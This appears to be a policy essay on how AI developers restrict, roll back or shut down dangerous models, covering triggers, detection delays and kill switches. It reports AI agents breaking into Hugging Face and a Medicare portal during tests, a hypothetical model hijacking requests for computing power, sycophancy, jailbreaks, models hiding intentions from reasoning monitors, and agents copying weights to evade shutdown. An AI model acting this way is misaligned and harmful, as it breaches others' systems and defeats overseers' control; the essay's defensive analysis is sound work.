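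Tests can also miss the danger. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports on a paper of 13 November in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model might refuse a direct request but help after a long conversation. If the trigger is a single test, the developer has a reason to make the model pass it and no duty to act on a danger the test cannot detect.

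An incident is harder to dispute, but it comes late, and somebody has to notice it. Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models shows how difficult noticing can be. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A promise to withdraw a model after an incident would have been useless during the seven months when nobody knew about the January break-in, so such a promise also needs a duty to look for incidents.

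A trigger based on judgement can take account of evidence that no test or list of incidents anticipated. The documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to Anthropic's "increased uncertainty" after the break-ins, so these events affected its risk assessment even though they happened in tests. But it is hard to hold a company to such a trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates it "very unlikely" that the models have severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company. If new evidence changed this rating to "somewhat unlikely", an outsider could not tell whether the company ought to withdraw either model.

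Developers can combine test results, incidents and judgement. A specified test result or incident should force a decision by a fixed time, so that nobody inside the company can put it off. The people making the decision can then judge whether the danger is real. They should also be free to withdraw a model without such a result or incident.

### How often a confirmed alarm is false

Even a good test produces many false alarms when dangers are rare. Suppose 2% of the credible reports a developer receives describe a severe problem. The developer's test confirms 90% of those and wrongly confirms 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 reports, 20 describe a severe problem, and the test confirms 18 of them. It also confirms 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 67 confirmed reports, or 27%, describe a severe problem.

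| Invented example | Severe reports remaining | Other reports remaining | Chance that a remaining report is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one confirmation | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| After a second, independent confirmation | 16.2 | 2.45 | 87% |

If the second test fails to confirm the report, the chance of danger falls back to about 4%. A developer that requires two confirmations will withdraw far fewer models by mistake, but it will miss nearly 4 of the 20 severe problems.

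The jump to 87% depends on the tests being independent, meaning that the second test is no more likely to confirm a false report because the first one did. If the same team repeats the same tasks, it will probably repeat its errors. If the second test repeats half of the 49 false confirmations, two confirmations mean only a 40% chance of danger. The second tester should therefore come from another organisation and use a different method.

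The 2% figure is an assumption, and the right figure varies from model to model. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and only two that worked for a specific task. Attempts are not credible reports, but this suggests that severe jailbreaks of a well-protected model are rare. They are presumably more common when an attacker can break the safeguards for less than $300. If 10% of reports were severe, a single confirmation would mean a 67% chance of danger, so a developer with weak safeguards has less justification for waiting for a second.

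### Waiting for the second test

In the invented example of the previous section, withdrawal was worth its cost to society once the chance of danger reached 15%. One confirmation already puts the chance above 15%, so the developer shouldn't just carry on until the second result arrives. Suppose the $10 billion of harm and the $1.5 billion cost of withdrawal would both build up evenly over 50 weeks. If the second test takes a week, leaving the model on sale during that week would cause about $54 million of expected harm, while suspending it would cost $30 million.

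This is a fairly narrow margin. Customers suffer much of the disruption on the first day, when they have to switch models. The benefit would disappear if switching cost an extra $24 million, or if a rival's model could do half of the same harm. Blocking only the dangerous use might therefore be better than suspending the whole service, if the developer can make the restriction work in time. The case for suspension is much stronger if the technique is already public, because the harm may then be concentrated in the week the developer spends waiting.

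If the model stays on sale until the second test is finished, the developer earns revenue from any delay. A commitment should therefore require the model to be automatically suspended or restricted from the first confirmation until the second tester reports, which would give the developer a reason to get the test done quickly. The commitment should also require the developer to arrange for that tester in advance, since negotiating access and confidentiality could easily take longer than the test.

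When people are already being hurt, the developer shouldn't wait for a second test. The 2% figure describes reports of what a model might do, and it has little bearing on an attack that investigators can watch in progress. They may need to check that they have the right model, but they can do that after suspending it.

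## Choosing between restriction, rollback and shutdown

A developer can sometimes deal with a confirmed danger without withdrawing the whole model. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists restrictions on who can use the model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, with full shutdown as the last option. Developers can combine these measures and apply them manually or automatically.

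### Four kinds of restriction

Blocking particular people or groups works against misuse by a few customers whom the developer can identify, and has almost no effect on other customers. It fails if the abuser opens a new account or reaches the model through another company's product, since the developer may know only who built the product. An allowlist cuts off everyone except approved customers. That helps when the developer can't tell who the attackers are, but most of the people who lose access will have done nothing wrong, and an attacker who breaks into an approved account can use the model again.

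Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications. They suit dangers that grow with the volume of use. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. People use the agents to destabilise a small country's government and to hunt for trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved, then lifts it again some months later. Caps disrupt heavy users with legitimate work the most. They are nearly useless when a single answer could do the damage, such as a method for making a pathogen, and attackers can get around them by spreading requests over many accounts.

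A developer can also remove the feature that makes the model dangerous. It might filter outputs, stop customers from fine-tuning the model, limit how far the model can act on its own, or shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once). These changes can break customers' products. For example, prompts longer than the new window will fail. Some developers might prefer to train the dangerous ability out of the model, but this takes time and may not work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability, so another jailbreak could bring those outputs back.

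Limits on use suit models that are too risky in some settings but acceptable in others. A model that occasionally invents facts may be acceptable for drafting letters but not for running a power station. The developer can ban high-stakes applications, offer a narrower version of the model, or stop it from using tools such as a web browser. To enforce a ban, the developer has to know what customers use the model for, which they may not disclose. Cutting off tools is easier to enforce and is an obvious response to a model that attacks other systems, but it makes the model useless as an agent.

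### Rollback and shutdown

The 2023 scheme has no separate category for rollback, which appears mainly as a fallback for customers who lose the newer model. Rollback works best when a recent change caused the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with false statements. According to *M-CARE* (2026), OpenAI restored the earlier version within days. Engineers also use rollback for ordinary faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that they resolved 15.2% of incidents by undoing a change to software or settings.

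Going back to a less capable model is a bigger step, because customers lose abilities they may have been paying for. It also fails if the older model has the same fault. In another invented case, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. Its developer shuts it down and refuses to bring back any earlier model before testing it for the same tendency.

Even a safe older model may not work with the systems built around the new one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a recovery procedure that developers test in advance. They may need to restore old settings and versions of connected tools, as well as an earlier copy of an agent's stored memory if the newer model has changed it.

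Shutdown is for dangers that the developer does not yet understand or cannot confine to particular users, features or uses. In the 2023 scheme, it can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines, destroying the model, or barring its return until independent reviewers approve. The 2023 paper gives two early examples. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many people to depend on it, and the paper raises the concern that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are built into many products.

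### What later work has changed

Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps most of this scheme but adds more ways to stop agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends reducing a suspect agent's freedom in steps. The operator can disconnect its tools, let it only simulate its actions, or require a person to approve each one. *SoK* also recommends revoking the agent's passwords and other credentials while keeping a record of its session for investigators. These measures are milder than shutdown because the model can still answer questions.

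Developers have also replaced a model for only some requests. According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Anthropic did something similar when it had Opus 4.8 answer the requests that Fable 5's new classifier blocked. Partial rollback of this kind leaves most users unaffected, but it relies on a classifier to recognise the dangerous requests.

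Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that accidents and deliberate resistance by an AI system call for different responses. If several AI systems are reacting to one another in a way that keeps escalating, an automatic "circuit breaker" can separate them, and operators can reset it quickly, as stock exchanges do after halting trading. If a system is working against its operators, they should escalate deliberately and keep each restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it sooner would return them to the original situation. Gruetzemacher's most extreme measures include shutting down power grids, which no developer could promise to do. But the warning about lifting restrictions too soon also applies to a single company's model, and the 2023 paper also called for extensive testing before any return to service.

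Graduated responses have spread to policy. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order a company to limit access to a system, restrict its abilities or shut it down, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which mentions reduced access and rollback to a previous version, and says full removal from the market "can be considered" as a last resort. The paper criticises the framework for leaving unclear what would trigger these steps.

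Companies have been slower to build the means to restrict, roll back or shut down a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for platforms with documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. It found four vendors that offered these in part. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for exercises and standard playbooks.

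### A rule for choosing

A developer should take the mildest measure that brings the risk below its threshold within the time available. If it cannot show that anything milder than a shutdown will work in time, it should shut the model down first and look for a milder measure afterwards.

The "mildest" measure should mean the one that least harms users and the people they serve. If it meant the one that least harms the developer's revenue, a company could justify keeping a profitable feature and cutting off a hospital's access to the model.

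The time available depends on how soon serious harm could happen, so it shrinks sharply once a jailbreak becomes public. The time a measure takes must include testing, since a filter written in an hour is of little use if it takes days to find out whether it works. For agents, the time available may be only seconds. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that operators should always be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the system can carry it out. People cannot deliberate that quickly, so software has to apply the first restriction. O'Brien and colleagues note that in 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

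The second half of the rule prevents a developer from trying one mild measure after another while people get hurt. It is less harsh than it may seem, because a developer can test many restrictions before it needs them. Hardly anyone can prove within hours that a new filter will stop a determined attacker, but a developer that already knows it can turn off file uploads in ten minutes, and which attacks depend on uploads, will often be able to avoid a shutdown. A developer that has prepared nothing will have to shut down more often, which gives it a commercial reason to prepare.

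A developer can still use mild restrictions on weaker evidence than a shutdown would require. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for measures such as filtering and a high one for withdrawing the model. The two thresholds are compatible as long as the developer doesn't assume that a mild restriction is enough just because it has imposed one.

### A narrow failure and a broad one

Suppose a developer has promised that its model will give serious help with hacking fewer than 10 times a week, and that it will get back under that limit within 24 hours of confirming a breach. (A limit of 10 would be far too high for biological weapons.) The developer then discovers that attackers are getting such help 400 times a week.

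In the narrow failure, the jailbreak works only if the attacker hides the request inside an uploaded image. In the broad failure, the jailbreak works in ordinary text on every kind of hacking task, and attackers have a program that keeps rewriting it. Only a tenth of the dangerous answers in the broad failure involve images. The table gives the number of dangerous answers a week that would remain after each measure.

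| Measure (invented figures) | Time to apply and test | Narrow failure | Broad failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block known abusers | 1 hour | 200 | 200 |
| Cut everyone's request limit by 90% | 1 hour | 40 | 40 |
| Turn off image uploads | 2 hours | 0 | 360 |
| All three together | 2 hours | 0 | 18 |
| Train a new classifier | 5 days | 4 | Unknown |
| Roll back to an older model | 30 hours | 0 | 0 |
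| Shut down | 3 hours | 0 | 0 |

For the narrow failure, the developer should turn off image uploads. Customers who need images lose a useful feature, but everyone else can keep using the model. After five days the new classifier brings the figure down to four, so the developer can turn uploads back on. Shutting down the whole model would have disrupted users much more without achieving anything extra.

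For the broad failure, no restriction is enough. Even all three together leave 18 dangerous answers a week, assuming each works as well in combination as it does alone. The older model would solve the problem, but the developer needs 30 hours to check that the jailbreak doesn't produce dangerous answers there too. The developer should therefore shut down the new model within three hours and offer the older one the next day. If it had tested the older model beforehand, it could have rolled back immediately, with almost no interruption for customers.

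The developer might want to keep serving a few trusted customers during the broad failure. In the 2023 paper's version, users of a leaked model find jailbreaks faster than another company can patch them. That company considers limiting access to an allowlist of approved customers but decides against it, because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

### What a shutdown breaks

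O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could cause deaths or serious economic harm in some industries. The amount of harm depends more on whether anyone can still do the work without the model than on how often the organisation uses it. If a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters, its doctors can write them instead, with some delay. If it uses the model to decide which referrals are urgent and no longer has staff who can do this, patients may wait dangerously long.

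Software firms usually have more alternatives, but their customers may lose service before engineers can switch models. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says a withdrawal could disrupt workflows overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs another security company, expects smaller firms to be more exposed because they have less money to spend on several models. People who depend on a public service also cannot go elsewhere. If a benefits office relies on one model to process claims and loses it, claimants have to wait until processing resumes.

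These warnings are mostly plausible, but there is little evidence yet of what happens when an essential service loses its model, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after only three days on sale.

Agents create a different problem because a shutdown can interrupt them halfway through a task. An agent might have paid a supplier but not recorded the payment, so its replacement pays again. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* notes that recovery may require another transaction to cancel out the first, and that some actions cannot be undone. Operators should identify those actions before they let an agent take them.

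If the danger is a jailbreak unrelated to the agent's task, the operator can let the agent reach a safe stopping point. If the agent itself is misbehaving, the operator should revoke its credentials immediately, even if this leaves a mess, since the agent might use extra time to do more damage. Many organisations seem unready for either. ITPro reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

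### The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025

Some users also become attached to a particular model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with no transition period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. By noon the next day, after many complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He later admitted that suddenly removing models that people used in their work "was a mistake", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

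*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% expressed a personal attachment, with users calling it a friend or companion. Lai also concludes that people objected strongly to having no choice. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so the percentages don't measure how common such dependence was among ChatGPT's users. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months, which shows that the protest lasted, but also found them by searching for the hashtag.

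OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had announced the date two weeks earlier and explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth (OpenAI, 2026). By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, but 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025 would be 700,000 people.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, and it reversed the decision within about a day. The episode does not show how users would react if a company told them that a model was dangerous. They might accept the loss more readily, but some people liked GPT-4o for the same warmth that worried its critics, and OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that users attached to such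 a model may actively oppose its withdrawal. A company that withdraws a model for safety reasons may face the same pressure to restore it, so it should set the conditions for the model's return before the complaints arrive.

### How to make a shutdown less harmful

The best protection is a substitute that customers have already tried. Developers can name an older model as the fallback for each new one, and customers can switch to it for an hour now and then to see what breaks. For safety-critical work, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the fallback might be ordinary software or a human operator. They also want contracts to require fallback plans.

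A named substitute must stay available in a fixed form. Wu notes that OpenAI offered the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o through its API but removed it in February 2026 without providing a permanent copy. Customers who had tuned their products to it could fall back only on a version from November 2024, which might behave differently.

Barlet advises organisations not to depend on one provider. This protects them from a fault in one company's model, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models at once. Hospitals and other essential services therefore need a way to continue at least their most urgent work without any frontier model.

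Staged shutdown can give these services more time. The developer first cuts off new and anonymous users, then ordinary customers, and finally the safety-critical ones. This makes sense if each stage removes a good part of the danger, as it would if unknown attackers were misusing the model, but much less sense if the model itself is faulty. In the 2023 paper's case of the model that hijacks requests, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users. These customers, who are the most vulnerable, keep getting unrelated responses to about 15% of their requests.

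Developers can rarely announce the date of an emergency withdrawal in advance, but they can warn customers that one might happen. Platformer argues that people deserve at least several months' notice before losing a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Developers can promise long notice for ordinary retirements when they sell a model, and say that they may give none if the model is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues say that developers' contracts should exempt safety withdrawals from guarantees of uninterrupted service, so that developers don't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model. When developers withdraw a dangerous model, they should contact safety-critical customers first.

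### The shutdown mechanism as a target

Some critics of kill switches think that building one would create a new danger. A Washington Examiner opinion article makes this claim in its title, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares a kill switch to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while still giving the government access. A year later researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The article warns that a kill switch would likewise become a point of failure as banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents.

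The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it first appears, as the article partly concedes. The chip's flaw threatened the secrecy of people's messages, whereas someone who captured a kill switch could interrupt a service. The developer of a hosted model can already stop serving it, with or without a promise to do so, so an attacker who gained control of the developer's serving systems could cause an outage today.

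However, a faster shutdown mechanism is also a more attractive target. An attacker acting alone would struggle to trigger a shutdown that needs twenty people in six data centres, but if one command stops the model everywhere, the attacker has to steal only one person's access. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown and by keeping the controls separate from its ordinary systems. A second approval takes a little time, which the developer should count when deciding whether it can act fast enough.

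Attackers who can set off an automatic trigger might not need to break into the controls. In the case of the hijacked requests, the automatic limit takes effect once users mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. A hostile group could pass that threshold by marking good responses as unsatisfactory. Automatic triggers that outsiders can influence should therefore start only a mild or brief restriction, which staff then review.

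Gruetzemacher recommends that if someone tampers with a circuit breaker, the system should disconnect by default. This is the right choice when the system might be dangerous, because an attacker cannot keep it running by sabotaging the breaker. But an attacker who wants an outage can then cause one by damaging the breaker. Essential customers would be better protected if their fallback model ran under separate controls, so that one stolen password could not stop both models.

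## Carrying out a withdrawal and how long it takes

A promise to withdraw a dangerous model within two hours means little until the developer specifies when the two hours start. If they start when the chief executive gives the order, the model may already have been dangerous for a week.

The whole delay has five parts. Detection ends when somebody at the developer notices a sign of trouble. Confirmation ends when staff have checked the sign well enough to act on it, and decision ends when a person with authority orders the withdrawal. Execution is carrying out that order, and verification is checking that nothing still runs the model. O'Brien and colleagues use broader stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. The finer division is more useful for finding delays because different people cause them; for example, engineers can speed up execution but can't make executives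 decide.

### Where the hours go

Suppose a model starts giving attackers dangerous help and the developer notices a week later. The developer's staff take a day to confirm the problem, its leaders take six hours to decide to shut the model down, and its engineers take two hours to do it.

| Stage (invented figures) | Hours | Hours saved by halving it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 168 | 84 |
| Confirmation | 24 | 12 |
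| Decision | 6 | 3 |
| Execution | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | |

Verification adds nothing to the total time if the checks find that the model has stopped everywhere, but if they find a forgotten copy, execution wasn't finished.

Halving the execution time saves 1 hour out of 200, while halving the detection time saves 84. The benefit of earlier detection can be even greater. Suppose the developer learned of the problem at hour 168 because someone posted the jailbreak online, and many more people then started using it. If the developer had found the jailbreak itself at hour 84, it would have finished the withdrawal at hour 116, two days before the post.

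Carrying out a withdrawal is the step that a developer can most honestly promise to do quickly, because it can practise and time the work. No developer can guarantee that it will notice a danger within a week if it doesn't yet know how to look for it.

### How long detection has taken

Two incidents in 2026 suggest that a week may be optimistic. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* credits Hugging Face with ending it two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI got in touch that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. A security alert on 19 July started an investigation, and on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI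 traced it to its own agents. Even an instant shutdown mechanism at OpenAI would not have shortened the attack, because nobody there knew during it that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that an internal team noticed related misbehaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't grasp the significance of that earlier misbehaviour. For the purpose of withdrawing a model, a danger has been detected only when the warning sign reaches somebody who can act on it.

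The other incident took far longer to come to light. On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the access at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Emails and text messages released by the Australian government in November and cited by Information Age show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

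OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September that its agent had accessed a government health portal. It said it had spent the weeks before that "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The report went to an email address for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining about OpenAI's delay, but he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the access.

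Both incidents involved agents in internal tests, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so they are an imperfect guide to released models. A released model has many more people watching it, and some of them will report problems, as Amazon did with Fable 5. But the developer may see less of what its customers do. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made some Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. Its tests had missed the problem, the symptoms differed between platforms, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Few people would want a developer to drop those protections to find dangers sooner.

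### What faster detection costs

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by trying to detect misbehaviour much sooner. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes automated tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity in a training run or evaluation. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run. This nearly eliminates the decision stage, because pausing is the default.

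If the developer in the example could do the same for its product, detection and confirmation would take half an hour each, and the decision would take no time. The total would fall from 200 hours to 3, of which execution would take 2. Halving the execution time would then cut the total by a third, so a fast shutdown mechanism becomes much more valuable once detection is fast.

How much the tools achieve depends partly on when the first 30 minutes begin. Fortune counts them from the moment the tools detect something, while The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* counts them from the activity itself. Only The Next Web's version would limit how long an agent could misbehave unnoticed. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power a run needs, so extending it to every customer's requests would be expensive for a developer.

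OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test favors the monitors, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the attack. The monitors also depend heavily on the model's written reasoning. Fortune notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company tries to train its models so that they don't learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

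### Switching off every place where a model runs

After deciding to withdraw a model, the developer has to shut it down in up to seven kinds of places. Different teams can work on these at the same time, so carrying out the withdrawal takes as long as the slowest shutdown.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How to check that it has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's apps and API | The developer | Send test requests from outside accounts, in every region and under every name the model has |
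| Cloud resellers | The reseller, at the developer's request | Send test requests as a customer of each reseller, and ask for its usage records |
| Government and private installations | Whoever runs the machines | Get written confirmation, or inspect the machines if the contract allows it |
| Customers' fine-tuned versions | The developer or the cloud company hosting them | Compare a list of all versions made from the model with a list of those switched off |
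| Queued jobs | The developer or reseller that accepted them | Look for waiting jobs, and for any that finish after the cut-off |
| Running agents | The developer can stop inference; the customer controls the agent's software and accounts | Look for open sessions and for new activity under the agent's credentials |
| The developer's internal use | Its research, engineering and security teams | Look for machines that have the weights loaded, and for computing that no approved job explains |

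A developer can withdraw a model most easily from its own apps and API, where it only has to refuse new requests and cut off answers in progress. To withdraw it from cloud resellers, the developer must also contact each company and rely on that company's procedures. This needn't take long. Anthropic and its partners cut off Fable 5 within five hours of the government's order. Without an emergency, resellers can be much slower. Anthropic released a fix for one of its 2025 faults on 4 September, and it reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September. Those two weeks are a poor estimate of how long a withdrawal would take, because a fix needs more testing than a shutdown, but Amazon's later date shows that a developer can't assume its partners have finished when it has.

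Private installations could be the slowest to shut down. If a government agency runs a model on a network with no outside connection, the developer can only ask the agency to stop. The public might lose access within an hour while the agency goes on using the model for days, perhaps for good reasons. The contract should name someone the developer can reach at night, set a deadline for shutting the model down, and specify what proof the agency will provide.

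Fine-tuning means training a model further on a customer's own examples. The resulting version usually has its own name, and may have its own weights, so it can keep working after the developer blocks the original. O'Brien and colleagues say a developer should be able to retract particular fine-tuned versions, among other restrictions. To do this, the developer needs a record of which versions came from which model.

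Queued jobs are easy to overlook. Customers with thousands of documents to process often submit them together and collect the results later. If the system checks a model's availability only when it accepts a job, it may run the job hours after the model is withdrawn. The developer should clear the queue or have the system check again before each job starts.

Stopping inference keeps an agent from choosing new steps, but the software that carries them out often runs on the customer's machines. A file transfer or scheduled program that the agent has already started will keep going. The software may also switch automatically to a fallback model and resume the same task, which is helpful if the agent was paying invoices but dangerous if it was attacking another company. The customer therefore needs its own way to stop the task. According to Axios, MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch" lets an operator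 halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs.

Internal use comes last in the table, but it should come first when the danger is the model's own behaviour. OpenAI began stopping the relevant evaluations on 19 July. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. That autumn, OpenAI built a mechanism that stops inference directly, so staff don't have to find each research job separately.

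### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the best public record of a rollback from start to finish. OpenAI began releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. It monitored how people used the model, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that free users had the old version back overnight, while paying users were due to get it later on 29 April.

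The episode lasted about five days, and the rollback took about one of them. That is a much larger share than in the 200-hour example, because the fault was obvious to millions of people within a weekend. The rollback also took several times as long as the Fable 5 cut-off. OpenAI attributes the 24 hours to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems, concerns that matter less to a company that is only switching a model off. Changing the system prompt first was sensible because it reduced the harm during the rollback.

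OpenAI might also have caught the fault before release. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

### Checking that nothing still runs

Test requests can easily miss a few forgotten servers that are still running a withdrawn model. In 2025, one fault at Anthropic initially sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. If a withdrawn model were still answering 0.8% of requests, a tester who sent 100 would have a 45% chance of getting no answer. The tester would have to send about 370 for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

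Even this assumes that each request is equally likely to reach any server. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. Hundreds of messages in one conversation might test only one server, so the tester should use many separate conversations and accounts.

Developers also need to check related models. Anthropic undid a faulty software change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. Eight days later, after noticing that users' complaints fitted the same fault, it undid the change for Claude Opus 3. Before an emergency, developers would need a list of every model and version that might share a danger.

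Test requests show only whether users can get an answer. To find out whether inference has stopped, somebody has to check which machines have the weights loaded and account for the computing power in use. A different team from the one that carried out the withdrawal should do this, because people tend to check the places they remembered to switch off.

### What a withdrawal cannot reach

A developer can't recall open weights, stolen copies, or models that other people have trained on the withdrawn model's outputs. A model trained this way has its own weights on its owner's machines, and it may have picked up part of the dangerous ability. The developer could ask the owner to stop using it, or sue if the training broke the developer's terms of service, but neither would work within hours.

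The developer also cannot stop software that the model wrote or started if it runs on other people's computers, or revoke access the model has gained to their systems. Willison recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials OpenAI had found during its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A less alert victim might have stayed exposed long after OpenAI stopped its agents. The developer should therefore warn victims as part of the withdrawal, as soon as it knows who they are.

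All of these leftovers accumulate while the model runs. In the 200-hour example, attackers have had 198 hours to collect outputs by the time the engineers start work.

### Whether a switch would stop agents that have spread

People disagree about whether a developer could still shut down agents that had spread beyond its own systems. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, thinks a kill switch "probably would work on a lot of AIs for now". In an interview reported by Zee News, he said this was feasible while a system stays in one physical location, though data centres are so large that each would need many switches. He added that a kill switch might soon fail if a swarm of agents had already hacked its way across the internet.

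The Indian Express claims that most experts consider kill switches impractical, though it cites no survey. It suggests that future agents might work together to dismantle a switch, and that using one in time would require constant monitoring of everything the agents do. MuleSoft claims that its product's stop command works even if an agent tries to evade it. That may be true of a business agent on a company's own platform, but it is little evidence about a system that can break into other networks. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop an AI system designed to evade them.

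Much of this disagreement depends on what "spread" means. An agent can be active in a hundred companies' networks while all of its inference happens in the developer's data centres. The developer could then halt all its decisions at once by stopping inference, although programs it had left behind would keep running. The developer loses this control if the agent copies its weights to machines outside those data centres and can run them there.

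Running a copy is harder than making one. Anthropic noted in 2025 that its models were too large for a single chip and ran across tens of chips or more. An escaped frontier model would need a cluster of suitable hardware, probably in a company's data centre, where the owner could find it and switch it off. This makes Coxon's optimism about the present reasonable. But the owner would have to notice the model, and an agent might instead run on a smaller open-weight model that works almost anywhere.

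In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would stop working without valid authorisation. These could also disable escaped copies of a model. Axios notes that the chips would need better protection against tampering and that the countries with access to them would have to coordinate. The Indian Express expects the necessary design changes to take years. Until then, the best protection is to stop agents before they can copy anything. OpenAI took nine days to discover the July attack, and that delay is therefore more worrying than any known weakness in its shutdown mechanism.

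### Rehearsing a withdrawal

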